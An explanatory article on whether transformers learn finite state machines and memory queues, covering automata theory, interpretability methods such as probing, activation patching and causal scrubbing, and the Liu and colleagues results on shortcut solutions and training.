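# Do transformers learn state machines? Finite automata and memory queues in trained networks

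## State machines, queues and transformers

A finite automaton, or state machine, is a device that is always in one of a finite set of states and moves to its next state by a fixed rule each time it receives an input. A transformer is the type of neural network behind current large language models, and nothing in its design corresponds to the automaton's current state. But transformers trained on examples of an automaton's behaviour learn to predict it, often over sequences with many times more inputs than the network has layers. Researchers have been examining the internal workings of such networks to find out how they do this.

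Many ordinary tasks involve keeping track of a state. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, mention following a conversation, navigating, reasoning about code and playing games. Code is perhaps the clearest case. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) classifies state tracking by what a program does to its variables. It may set a variable once and never change it, overwrite it, update it from its own old value (x = x + 5), or swap it with another variable. A finite automaton can track the variables if there are finitely many of them and each has finitely many possible values. Researchers mostly use small artificial machines instead of real programs or prose because, as *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) explains, they then have the exact sequence of hidden states to compare with the network, which natural language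 doesn't provide.

### Automata and semiautomata

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, start from the semiautomaton, which has three parts: a finite set Q of states, a finite set Σ of input symbols, and a transition function δ that takes a state and an input and returns the next state. Given a starting state q₀ and a sequence of inputs σ₁, σ₂, σ₃ and so on, the semiautomaton passes through the states

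qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ).

The past affects the future only through the current state. Two input histories that end in the same state are interchangeable from then on.

An automaton is a semiautomaton with outputs. In the simplest version, each state has an output, and several states may share the same one. For example, a one-dimensional gridworld is a line of cells with a wall at each end, where each input moves a walker one cell left or right unless a wall is in the way. The states are the cells. If the only outputs are "at a wall" and "not at a wall", all the middle cells have the same output, but the same moves from two of these cells can lead to different outputs later.

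Parity is the standard small example. The state is a single bit that records whether the number of 1s so far is even (0) or odd (1). An input of 0 leaves the bit alone and an input of 1 flips it, so δ(q, 0) = q and δ(q, 1) = 1 − q. Starting from q₀ = 0, the input 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 gives:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| State before | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
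| State after | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The final state is 1, which is correct because the input contains three 1s. You can also get this answer by counting the 1s, dividing by two and taking the remainder. This method doesn't use the intermediate states or depend on the order of the inputs. Counting alone doesn't work in the gridworld, because order matters there. If a walker starts at the left wall, "left, right" leaves the walker one cell away from the wall, while "right, left" brings the walker back to it.

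Liu and colleagues define *simulating* a semiautomaton as producing the correct state after every input in the sequence, by any internal method. A network can therefore simulate the parity machine by counting the 1s and checking whether the total is odd, or by flipping a bit at each 1.

### Queues

A queue stores items and returns them in the order they arrived (first in, first out). *Enqueue* adds an item at the back, and *dequeue* removes the item at the front and returns it. If A is enqueued and then B, the first dequeue returns A. If C is then enqueued, the next dequeue still returns B.

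A queue with limited room, holding items from a finite set, is a finite automaton. Its state is the whole list of contents in order, and each operation turns one list into another by a fixed rule (with some convention for the edge cases, say that a full queue ignores new items and an empty queue ignores dequeues). The trouble is the number of states. With k kinds of item and room for n of them, there are

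1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ

possible lists, one term for each length from empty to full. Ten kinds of item and five places already make 111,111 states.

A queue with no limit on its length is not a finite automaton. Suppose a machine with N states behaved exactly like an unlimited queue of zeros and ones. Choose m so that 2ᵐ is greater than N. There are 2ᵐ ways to fill the queue with m items, so at least two of them leave the machine in the same state. The machine then returns the same items in both cases over the next m dequeues, so its output is wrong in at least one of them.

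For some purposes only the queue's *occupancy* matters, meaning the number of items it holds. In the limited queue this number runs from 0 to n. Each enqueue raises it by one unless the queue is full, and each dequeue lowers it by one unless the queue is empty. The occupancy is therefore a counter with n + 1 states, six in the example above, and it moves exactly like the walker between two walls.

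*Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (Friedman, Panigrahi and Chen, 2024) applies this to ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that answers by matching the user's sentence against templates. ELIZA stores certain sentences, by default those with the word "my", in a memory queue. When a later input matches no template, it goes back to the oldest stored sentence, unless the queue is empty. In one of the paper's designs, a transformer tracks how many sentences are in the queue with a gridworld counter and uses the number of dequeues so far to find the next stored sentence. It does not need a separate copy of the queue's contents, because the whole conversation is still in its input.

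### The parts of a transformer

Most of the transformers discussed here are *decoder-only*, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as the standard design for the GPT, Gemini and Claude models. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains each part of this design.

The input is a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and usually single input symbols in an automaton experiment. The network turns each token into a vector, often adding information about its position. Each position then has its own running vector, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named the *residual stream*. Every layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it, so at any depth the residual stream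 is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

A layer has two components, attention and an MLP. Attention consists of several *heads* working in parallel, and heads are the only parts that move information from one position to another. To update position i, a head computes a score for each position j that it may read from. The score is the dot product of a "query" vector computed from the stream at i and a "key" vector computed from the stream at j, divided by the square root of their length. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights αᵢⱼ that add up to 1. The head then adds to the stream at i the sum

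Σ αᵢⱼ W xⱼ,

where xⱼ is the vector at position j and W is a matrix that the network learned in training.

The head's output depends on how the weights are distributed. In *soft attention*, they spread over many positions and the head returns an average. If a head spreads its weight evenly over the parity input 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, it returns 0.6, and multiplying that by the five inputs gives the number of 1s, which is three. In *hard attention*, all the weight goes to the position with the highest score, so the head in effect fetches one earlier item. Theorists also study a version in which positions tied for the highest score share the weight equally. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) sets out these variants. A real softmax never gives exactly zero weight to a position it can read, but it can come close enough to hard attention for practical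 purposes.

The MLP, or feed-forward block, consists of a linear map, a nonlinear function, and another linear map. It applies the same weights to each position separately, so it can transform what an attention head has gathered, for example by turning a count of three into "odd", but it cannot bring in information from other positions.

A *causal mask* restricts every head to the current position and earlier ones, so the prediction after the fifth input cannot depend on the sixth. This lets the network process a whole sequence in one pass and make a prediction at each position without using later inputs. After the last layer, a linear map converts the residual stream at each position into scores for the possible answers, which are the machine's states in a simulation task.

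Designers fix a transformer's number of layers before training. GPT-3 has 96, whether its input is ten tokens long or a thousand. In one pass, information from the first token can go through at most 96 rounds of attention and MLP before it affects the answer at the last token. A model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate text and reading it back, which is the idea behind chain of thought.

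A *recurrent network* works quite differently. It carries a vector hₜ forward through the sequence and updates it with the same function g at every step:

hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, uₜ),

where uₜ is the vector for the current input. This is the automaton's own equation with vectors in place of states. As Liu and colleagues point out, a recurrent network can simulate any semiautomaton as long as g is rich enough to represent δ. The price is speed, since step 100 has to wait for step 99, whereas a transformer handles all positions of a layer at once. The difference also shows in how well trained models hold up. In the experiments of *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, models with recurrent parts stayed correct far beyond their training lengths on all but the hardest of four classes of problem. Transformers failed to do so even on the easiest.

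### A hundred steps in a few layers

A transformer could copy the recurrent method by giving each step its own layer. Layer 1 would compute the state after the first input, layer 2 the state after the second, and so on. Li and colleagues call this the sequential algorithm. A network with L layers can process only L inputs this way, so a sequence of 100 inputs needs 100 layers.

Yet Liu and colleagues found that far shallower networks succeed. They trained transformers of 1 to 16 layers on 19 semiautomata, using random sequences of 100 inputs. For each of those with finitely many states, they obtained a network with more than 99% accuracy on new sequences from the same distribution. Memorisation cannot explain this accuracy, because the networks were trained on at most a million sequences, and even a machine with only two input symbols has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible sequences of that length.

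Liu and colleagues report the best of 20 training runs and describe the training as unstable, so these figures don't measure how reliably training succeeds. The more complex machines also needed deeper networks. But one good network of 16 layers or fewer is enough to rule out the one-step-per-layer account for sequences of 100.

In principle, each layer could take several inputs at a time, but a layer that treats every run of inputs as a separate case soon needs an enormous width. A four-layer network with 100 binary inputs would have to cover 25 inputs per layer, and there are about 33 million possible runs of 25 zeros and ones. To stay small, the network has to exploit some regularity in the machine, as counting does for parity, or combine the effects of inputs in parallel. Liu and colleagues call a solution a *shortcut* if its depth grows more slowly than the length of the sequence. Some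 shortcuts are exact, so the term does not imply that a solution is wrong.

### Outputs, states and rules

When someone says that a network "has learned" a state machine, they may mean that it produces the same outputs as the machine, that its internal vectors encode the machine's states, or that it computes those states by applying the machine's transition rule one step at a time. Each of these claims needs separate evidence.

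Comparing a network's outputs with the machine's shows whether they are correct, but only for the kind of sequences tested. As Zhang and Li (2026) stress in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, accuracy alone does not show what a model has learned. For example, Liu and colleagues trained networks to compute parity on sequences in which half the inputs were 1s on average, and accuracy fell when they changed that proportion. The change should not affect a network that flips a bit at each 1. Liu and colleagues suggest that the networks may instead count the 1s and have learned "odd" or "even" separately for each count familiar from training, which would cause errors on unfamiliar counts.

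A network encodes the states if the machine's current state can be recovered from the network's internal vector at a given position. For a recurrent network, this nearly follows from correct outputs. The vector hₜ is its only link with the past, so hₜ must differ between two histories that require different outputs later on. A transformer doesn't have to encode the state this way, because every later position can go back to the original inputs and work out the answer again. If the training task is to name the state, the vector after the last layer has to encode it, since a linear map reads the answer from that vector. It is therefore more informative to find the state in earlier layers, or in a network trained only on outputs.

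Even then, a vector can contain information that has no effect on the prediction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives three conditions for something inside a system to represent a property. It must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to do the task, and it must be possible for the representation to be wrong. For the walker on the line, this would mean that some internal vector varies with the cell, the prediction depends on this vector, and when the vector represents the wrong cell, the model makes the prediction that would be right for that cell.

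The claim about the rule is stronger still. It is that the network computes the state at step t from its own encoding of the state at step t − 1 and the new input, as δ prescribes. Matching internal vectors to states is not enough to show this. Philosophers ran into the same problem when they asked what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation, because the requirement is nearly empty if any mapping from physical states to machine states will do. Geiger and colleagues therefore also require that changing part of the system has the effect that the corresponding change would have in the computation. For example, if one overwrites a network's encoding of the parity bit after input 40 with the opposite value, every later prediction should flip if the network works by flipping the bit, but none should change if it counts the 1s afresh at each position.

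Li and colleagues trained transformers to give the order of a set of objects after a series of rearrangements. The networks learned to predict the order, but the researchers found no evidence that the networks computed it one rearrangement at a time, as a state machine would.

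## How researchers test for a state machine inside a network

Some researchers test a network for a state machine by choosing inputs and studying the outputs. But most of the evidence comes from tests that read the network's internal vectors or change them while it runs.

### Attention patterns

Attention weights are the easiest thing to inspect. For one input, a head's weights form a grid, with a row for each position that receives information and a column for each position that supplies it. If, at every closing bracket, a head put nearly all its weight on the matching opening bracket, it would be natural to conclude that the network matches brackets much as a parser does.

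*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examined this kind of inference using strings of balanced brackets with limited nesting. A standard parser keeps the open brackets on a stack, where the last item in is the first one out. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that put their weight on the last unmatched bracket, as expected if the network used a stack. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to at least 97% accuracy and found that most did not show this pattern. They also proved that a two-layer network can make the best possible predictions with completely uniform attention in its second layer, provided the first layer supplies each bracket's type and depth and the contributions of matched pairs cancel out. Inspecting the second layer's attention weights would then miss the structure, which is all in the vectors that the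 layer averages.

Attention weights show which positions a head attends to, but not what information it moves or whether anything later in the network depends on that information. A head can put 90% of its weight on one position and get almost nothing from it, if the matrix W maps that position's vector to something near zero.

### Probes

A linear probe tests whether a simple formula can recover a quantity from a network's internal vectors. To probe for the walker's cell, a researcher runs the trained network on many sequences and saves the residual-stream vector h at one layer, together with the true cell. The network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then uses some of these examples to fit a linear map that gives each cell c a score,

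w_c · h + b_c,

and takes the cell with the highest score as the probe's answer. The result is the probe's accuracy on the remaining examples. Repeating this at every layer shows how early the cell becomes readable. For a numerical quantity the probe is a linear regression, and the usual measure is R², the share of the quantity's variance that the regression accounts for. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

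The probe has to be simple because a powerful one may compute the state itself instead of reading it from the network. Suppose a network stores only the number of 1s so far, along one direction of its residual stream. A nonlinear probe could learn to convert that number into "odd" or "even", so it would appear to find parity even though the network never computed it. A linear probe could not do this, because its score rises or falls steadily with the count, while odd and even alternate.

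*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, recommends comparing each probe with a control. One control is the same kind of probe trained on randomly assigned labels. If a probe reaches 95% accuracy on the real states and 90% on random labels, most of its success comes from its own ability to fit patterns. The survey also warns against treating a probe's failure as proof that the information is absent, since the network may encode it in a form the probe cannot read. A probe's success shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

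### Activation patching

To find out whether a network uses a vector, researchers overwrite it and see whether the output changes. In *activation patching*, the replacement vector comes from another run. This method is also called "causal tracing" and "interchange intervention", according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024).

In the version that Li and colleagues use, the researcher starts with two inputs that have different answers. For parity, the "clean" input could be 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, which is odd, and the "corrupted" input 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, which is even. The researcher runs the network on the clean input and saves its internal vectors, then runs it on the corrupted input but replaces the vector at a chosen layer and position with the saved one. The network computes everything after that point as usual. If the answer moves from "even" towards "odd", the saved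 vector carried information that the rest of the network used.

The *normalised logit difference* measures how far the answer moves. For each run, let

LD = log p(clean answer) − log p(corrupted answer).

The score is then

NLD = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted).

Suppose the network gives "odd" a probability of 0.9 on the clean input, 0.25 on the corrupted input and 0.75 on the patched run, and gives "even" the rest. The three values of LD are log 9 ≈ 2.2, log ⅓ ≈ −1.1 and log 3 ≈ 1.1. The score is (1.1 + 1.1) / (2.2 + 1.1) ≈ 0.67, so the patch restored about two thirds of the difference. The score usually lies between 0 and 1, but it would be about 1.2 if the patch raised the probability of "odd" to 0.95. Barez and colleagues point out that the score can also become very large when the clean and corrupted runs hardly differ, because the denominator is then close to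 zero.

A high score alone is not evidence of a state. In the example, patching the first token's vector before the first layer scores exactly 1 only because it turns the corrupted input back into the clean one. A low score is also ambiguous, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites earlier findings that results depend on the replacement vectors and the measure, and that patching part of a vector can activate a normally dormant pathway.

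A cruder test is to set a component's output to zero and see whether performance drops. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) tries this on the attention heads of GPT-2 small, a small language model, and sets conditions for drawing conclusions from the result. The drop should be larger than for comparable heads, and it should be measured on data that wasn't used to select the head. The performance measure also needs to start high enough to fall, since accuracy already at chance level cannot get worse.

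### Present but not used

Probing and patching can give very different pictures of the same network. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. The input is a number N from 0 to 999, a base B from 2 to 30, and a digit position D, counted from the right starting at 0. The answer is

⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B. For example, 190 in base 7 is 361, so the digit at position 1 is 6. The formula reaches it in stages: 7¹ is 7, 190 / 7 is about 27.1, rounding down gives 27, and 27 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7.

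Three ten-layer networks, trained from different random starting points, averaged 99.83% accuracy on pairs of N and B that were not in their training data. If they follow the formula, its intermediate results should appear somewhere inside them, and linear probes did find them there:

| Quantity | Best R² from the network | Where | R² from N, B and D alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bᴰ | 1.00 | position of D, layer 0 | 0.25 |
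| N / Bᴰ | 0.96 | position of D, layer 2 | 0.50 |
| ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ | 0.96 | position of D, layer 2 | 0.50 |
| The answer | 0.94 | output position, layer 9 | 0.33 |

D comes after N and B in the input, so attention can bring information about all three to its position. The last column is a control, a linear regression on the three input numbers themselves, and it does much worse than the probes. The quantities also become most readable in roughly the order the formula needs them. On this evidence alone, one would probably conclude that the networks work through the formula step by step.

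Darade and Thorat then tested what the output positions, where the network produces its answer, read from the position of D. For each test question they chose three "donor" questions, one with a different N, one with a different B and one with a different D, each with a different answer from the original. At every layer they replaced what the output positions read from the position of D with the corresponding vectors from the donor. If the output positions were reading N / Bᴰ, all three donors should have changed the answer. But the networks gave the original answer every time when only N or only B differed, while when only D differed they gave the donor's answer 99.84% of the time and never the original one. The output positions therefore read information about D from that position, not the quotient.

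Two further tests fit this result. Blocking the output positions' attention to the position of D in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, but extending the block to layers 1 to 9 cut it to 35%. The networks therefore depend mostly on communication between positions in the early layers, some of it before the quotient is easiest to decode. The second test was a search for a small set of attention routes that could do the task alone. It showed that N, B and D reach the output positions along mostly separate paths, and that the networks still had 93.4% accuracy with only 28% of the possible connections between positions.

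Darade and Thorat also ran the probes on the untrained networks and could decode the intermediate quantities to a substantial degree, in some cases nearly as well as after training. For the two quotients, training closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained networks' R² and a perfect R². Darade and Thorat suggest that the architecture, the way numbers are split into tokens and the structure of the data can make such quantities readable without any learning.

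They rule out that the output positions use the quotients found at the position of D. They did not work out how the output positions combine N, B and D, and the formula's steps could take place there, so they do not claim that the networks never carry out the formula.

The same doubt applies to any claim that a network contains a state because a probe can read it. In the example of the walker on the line, an untrained attention head spreads its weight almost evenly, so its output already reflects the balance of left and right moves so far. That balance correlates with the walker's cell, so a probe would probably do better than chance even before the network was trained. A convincing probing result needs an untrained network for comparison, and then a patching test. Automata have an advantage over arithmetic here, because two histories that end in the same state are interchangeable. Replacing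 the supposed state vector with one from a different history that ends in the same state should change nothing, while replacing it with one from another state should change the later predictions to match that state.

### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, extends the swapping of equivalent activations to a test of a whole hypothesis. The researcher has to state which parts of the network matter, what each represents and which parts feed into which. The test then replaces every activation that, according to the hypothesis, can change without affecting the result.

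Suppose the hypothesis is that one attention head counts the 1s, an MLP turns the count into parity, and no other component affects the answer. The test works backwards from the output. For a reference input with three 1s, the MLP only has to represent "odd", so the researcher randomly picks another input with an odd number of 1s, say five. The head feeding the MLP now has to represent "five", so its output comes from a third input that also has five 1s. All other activations come from random inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still answer "odd". The researcher repeats this many times and compares the average loss with that of the unmodified network.

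Redwood Research prefers resampled activations to zeros or averages because these can create conditions that never occur in the network's normal use. The claim being tested is that a component carries no relevant information about the particular input, not that the network could work without the component.

In one application, Redwood Research tested an explanation of how a small transformer detects whether brackets balance. On the scale they used, 100% is the network's normal performance and 0% is its performance with shuffled labels. An explanation covering what three heads contribute and how two of them work scored 88%. Adding how the third works lowered the score to 72%. More detailed hypotheses allow more replacements, so they have more chances to fail. It is hard to say how good 72% is, and one of the method's developers later wrote that they did not really know what such numbers mean.

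Causal scrubbing cannot separate two features that always vary together in the data. If the walker in the test sequences never reached a wall, its cell would depend only on the balance of left and right moves, so a hypothesis about the cell and a hypothesis about the balance would both pass. A hypothesis can also pass without being complete. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the number of paths to resample can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis, as *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) notes.

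### Editing the model's earlier text

When a model reads its own earlier output, researchers can test whether it relies on that output by editing the text instead of the model's internal vectors. Friedman and colleagues did this with transformers trained on ELIZA conversations. They changed one of the model's earlier replies, kept the user's sentences the same, and looked at a later reply.

Suppose the user has said two sentences that go into the memory queue, followed by one that matches no template. ELIZA responds with the first memory. The researcher replaces this response with an ordinary one that uses no memory, and then the user says something else that matches no template. A model that tracks the queue from the user's sentences alone should use the second memory, because those sentences haven't changed. A model that counts its own memory responses should use the first memory again,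 because the edited conversation no longer contains any.

Each account predicts a specific reply, so the test can distinguish between them, and a reply that fits neither would count against both. The test shows which text the model depends on, but not how the model processes it. The real ELIZA would also never produce the edited conversation, so the model has to respond to something unlike its training data.

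### Signatures of candidate algorithms

Probing and patching are more informative when researchers know in advance what results to expect from each possible algorithm. Li and colleagues described four algorithms a transformer could use to track a sequence of rearrangements. For each one, they derived a *signature*, the pattern of probing and patching results it should produce across the layers.

Three of the four are easy to compare on a sequence of 16 inputs. The sequential algorithm handles one input per layer. An associative scan combines neighbouring inputs in pairs, then pairs of pairs, so the stretch that each vector covers doubles with every layer. A parallel algorithm finishes in a fixed number of layers, whatever the length, and for illustration this could be two. (The fourth works out a parity first and the rest of the state by a scan.) In the ideal case, a probe could read the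 correct state at this many of the 16 positions:

| After layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Associative scan | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Parallel, two layers | 1 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

In *prefix patching*, Li and colleagues corrupt only the first input, then restore the vectors from the uncorrupted run at the first k positions of one layer. In the scan, the first input affects the final answer through position 2 after layer 1, position 4 after layer 2, position 8 after layer 3 and position 16 after layer 4. A patch after layer 3 therefore has no effect on the answer unless it covers at least the first eight positions. In the sequential algorithm, covering the first three is enough, and in the parallel one the patch has to reach the last position. Plotted over layers and positions, the smallest patch that affects the answer traces a curve for the scan, a diagonal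 for the sequential algorithm and an L shape for the parallel one.

The researchers then run both tests on a trained network and compare the results with these patterns. In their permutation experiments, the networks matched either the scan or the version that starts with parity. A clear mismatch rules out an algorithm, at least in its ideal form. But Li and colleagues stress that a match is necessary but not sufficient evidence, because a signature shows where information is at each layer, not how the network combines it. For example, one network might work out the joint effect of any two neighbouring runs of inputs, while another might have memorised the combinations common in its training data. Both could show the same doubling pattern on familiar sequences, but the second would fail on combinations it had not learned.

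## How a few layers can do the work of many steps

The scan's doubling pattern is possible because a network can compute the combined effect of several inputs before it has computed the state they will act on. Liu and colleagues built a theory of shortcuts on this fact and proved that a transformer of modest width can simulate any finite automaton with a depth that grows only logarithmically with sequence length. For a large class of automata, the depth doesn't have to grow at all.

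### Combining rules instead of states

Fixing the input symbol in the transition function δ gives a function from states to states. For example, in a gridworld with four cells numbered 0 to 3, the input "right" (R) moves a walker from cell 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and from 2 to 3, and leaves a walker in cell 3 where it is. Listing the destinations in order of starting cell gives R = [1, 2, 3, 3]. For "left" (L), the list is [0, 0, 1, 2].

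Applying one such function after another gives a function of the same kind. Looking up each destination of the first list in the second gives the effect of R followed by R. Cell 0 goes to 1 and then to 2, cell 1 goes to 2 and then to 3, and so on, so the combined list is [2, 3, 3, 3].

Now take the eight inputs R, R, L, R, L, L, R, L. Three rounds of combining neighbours are enough to find their joint effect:

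| After layer | Inputs covered | Combined functions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | [2, 3, 3, 3], [1, 1, 2, 3], [0, 0, 0, 1], [0, 1, 2, 2] |
| 2 | 1–4, 5–8 | [2, 3, 3, 3], [0, 0, 0, 1] |
| 3 | 1–8 | [0, 1, 1, 1] |

According to the last list, a walker who starts in cell 0 ends in cell 0, and a walker who starts anywhere else ends in cell 1. Following the moves one at a time confirms this. From cell 0, for example, the walker visits cells 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0, 1 and 0.

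After layer 2, the network has computed the function for inputs 5 to 8, but not yet the walker's position after input 4. If it passed on only states, it would need that position before it could process inputs 5 to 8. The method works because composing functions is *associative*, which means neighbouring functions can be combined in any grouping as long as the inputs stay in order.

Simulation requires the state after every input, so each position needs its own combined function. Each position can combine its function with that of the position one step back in layer 1, two steps back in layer 2 and four steps back in layer 3. The function at position 7 then covers inputs 6–7 after layer 1, 4–7 after layer 2 and 1–7 after layer 3. An attention head that puts nearly all its weight on the right earlier position can fetch the function stored there, and the MLP can combine it with the local one.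 At the end, each position applies its function to the starting state.

Liu and colleagues proved that this approach works for every semiautomaton. For a set of states Q and a sequence of length T, a transformer needs

- depth O(log T),
- residual-stream vectors of length O(|Q|),
- attention width O(|Q|), and
- MLP width O(|Q|²),

where |Q| is the number of states and O(·) means "at most proportional to" for large values. Since each layer doubles the stretch covered, 100 inputs take about seven rounds of combining, and a million inputs take about 20. The widths are also easy to make sense of. A function is a list of |Q| destinations, and to combine two lists the network has to choose among |Q| possible destinations for each of |Q| starting states. There are 10 billion different functions on ten states, but the network doesn't need a separate unit for each of them. It only has to write down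 the one it is using.

The theorem says only that suitable weights exist, but some of Li and colleagues' permutation networks did show the signature of a scan.

### Machines made of counters and memories

The scan works for every machine because it doesn't rely on the structure of any particular one. A network that does use a machine's structure can need fewer layers. For parity, it can count the 1s and check whether the total is odd in just one layer, whatever the input length. The order of the inputs doesn't matter for parity, but Liu and colleagues showed that constant depth is also enough for many machines where order does matter.

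The construction uses the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, a 1965 result about breaking automata down into simple components, much like factoring a whole number into primes. For the machines in question, two types of component are enough. One is a counter modulo n, which adds up its inputs and keeps the remainder after division by n, and the other is a resettable memory, which keeps the last value written to it. The components form a *cascade*, in which each one receives the original input and the states of the components before it. One transformer layer can simulate either type of component, so the network's depth depends on the number of components and not on the length of the sequence.

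A ring with four stops, numbered 0 to 3, makes a good example. A vehicle starts at stop 0 and receives two kinds of input, "advance", which moves it one stop in its current direction, and "reverse", which turns it around. Order clearly matters here. But the direction depends only on whether the number of reversals so far is even or odd, so a parity counter can find it for every step at once. After that, each "advance" counts as +1 or −1, and a second counter adds these up modulo 4:

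| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | advance | reverse | advance | advance | advance | reverse |
| Reversals so far | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Direction | + | − | − | − | − | + |
| Movement | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Running total | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Stop | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Two rounds of counting do the job for six steps or for six thousand.

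The result covers all *solvable* machines. The term comes from group theory, where a group is a set of reversible operations that can be combined. A group is solvable if it can be broken down into stages so that the order of operations within each stage doesn't matter. On the ring, for example, once the direction is known, the remaining plus and minus ones can be added in any order. A machine is solvable if every group contained in its transition functions is solvable. The gridworld qualifies because its walls make moves irreversible, so its transition functions contain only the trivial group.

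A constant depth can still be large. The theorem's bound is O(|Q|² log |Q|) layers, which, ignoring constant factors, is a few hundred for a machine with ten states. A scan over 100 inputs takes about seven. The bound on the vector length, 2 to the power O(|Q| log |Q|), is around 10 billion for the same machine. So for most input lengths anyone would try, the scan is the smaller of the two guaranteed solutions. Some machines, such as the ring, can do far better than the general bound. For the gridworld, Liu and colleagues found a construction that uses two layers however many cells there are.

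### Machines that need more depth

The smallest group that isn't solvable is A5, the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps. It has no stage that one could split off and count first. A machine that only tracks which of five cups hides a ball has just five states, but its transition functions still generate A5 if its inputs shuffle the cups in enough different ways. Liu and colleagues give the number of states needed as 60, which is right if the state is the whole arrangement.

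For non-solvable machines, Liu and colleagues proved a limit that depends on an open question about logic circuits. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve if each gate can take any number of inputs and check whether enough of them are 1. NC¹ is the class that circuits can solve if each gate takes at most two inputs but the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Complexity theorists expect that some problems in NC¹ are not in TC⁰, but they haven't proved it.

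A theorem that David Barrington published in 1986 implies that tracking a non-solvable machine is as hard as any problem in NC¹. A transformer with constant depth, polynomial width and numbers of O(log T) bits can do no more than a TC⁰ circuit. If such a transformer could simulate an A5 machine at every length, every problem in NC¹ would be in TC⁰. Unless NC¹ and TC⁰ are equal, the depth has to grow with the length of the sequence.

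Whether TC⁰ and NC¹ differ still seems to be an open question in late 2026. In *VP ≠ VNP*, a post on the blog Computational Complexity from 24 November 2026, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discusses Anthropic's proof that circuits of additions and multiplications need more than polynomial size to compute a polynomial called the permanent. Fortnow calls it the field's most important result of the year so far, but writes that it gives no technique for separating traditional complexity classes. A proof that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ would be such a separation, but the post doesn't mention either class, so it is only indirect evidence that the question is still open.

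Even if the classes differ, the theorem wouldn't rule out current models tracking five shuffled objects. It concerns sequences that grow without limit, and a few dozen layers are enough for a scan over millions of inputs, though training may not find the scan.

### What training finds

Liu and colleagues obtained an accurate network for every finite machine they tried, though there are good reasons to expect this to be difficult. Even with four states and two input symbols, there are 65,536 possible transition tables, and the number grows extremely fast with more states. Problems closely related to breaking a machine into components are also computationally intractable in the worst case.

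The 19 machines included counters modulo 2 to 8, two or three parity bits side by side, rings with three and four stops, shuffles of four and five objects, gridworlds with four and nine cells, and brackets of two types nested up to four deep. During training, the network received the correct state at every position and saw fresh random sequences throughout. The shallowest networks to pass 99% varied a lot in depth:

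| Machine | States | Layers | Median accuracy of 20 runs at that depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets | 31 | 1 | 98.8% |
| Gridworld, nine cells | 9 | 2 | 100% |
| Ring with four stops | 8 | 3 | 99.7% |
| A5: even shuffles of five objects | 60 | 7 | 77.2% |
| A4: even shuffles of four objects | 12 | 10 | 74.1% |
| S4: all shuffles of four objects | 24 | 13 | 91.0% |
| S5: all shuffles of five objects | 120 | 13 | 91.2% |

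The third column reports the best of 20 runs at each depth. The machines at the top, which need only memories, were the easiest, followed by the ring, which agrees with the theory. However, A4 needed more layers than A5, even though A4 is solvable and A5 isn't. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may be because A5's 60 possible answers give the network more information to learn from than A4's 12.

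There is also a simpler reason not to expect a divide between solvable and non-solvable machines at this length. A scan over 100 inputs needs about seven layers, so a network with at least that many can run one for either kind of machine. Seeing the difference between constant and logarithmic depth would require training on a range of lengths and checking whether the required depth grows, which Liu and colleagues did not attempt. They had good results with longer sequences for most machines, but training became very unstable and expensive.

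Training was unreliable even at length 100. With two layers, the best parity network scored 99.8% but the median was 83.0%, and with 15 layers the median was 94.6%. Some networks lost accuracy as training continued. Adding layers could also lower accuracy, and for three parity bits side by side the best run fell from 99.9% with three layers to 80.6% with 16. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, helped with the rings but hurt brackets and gridworlds. Averaging the weights over recent training steps helped more generally.

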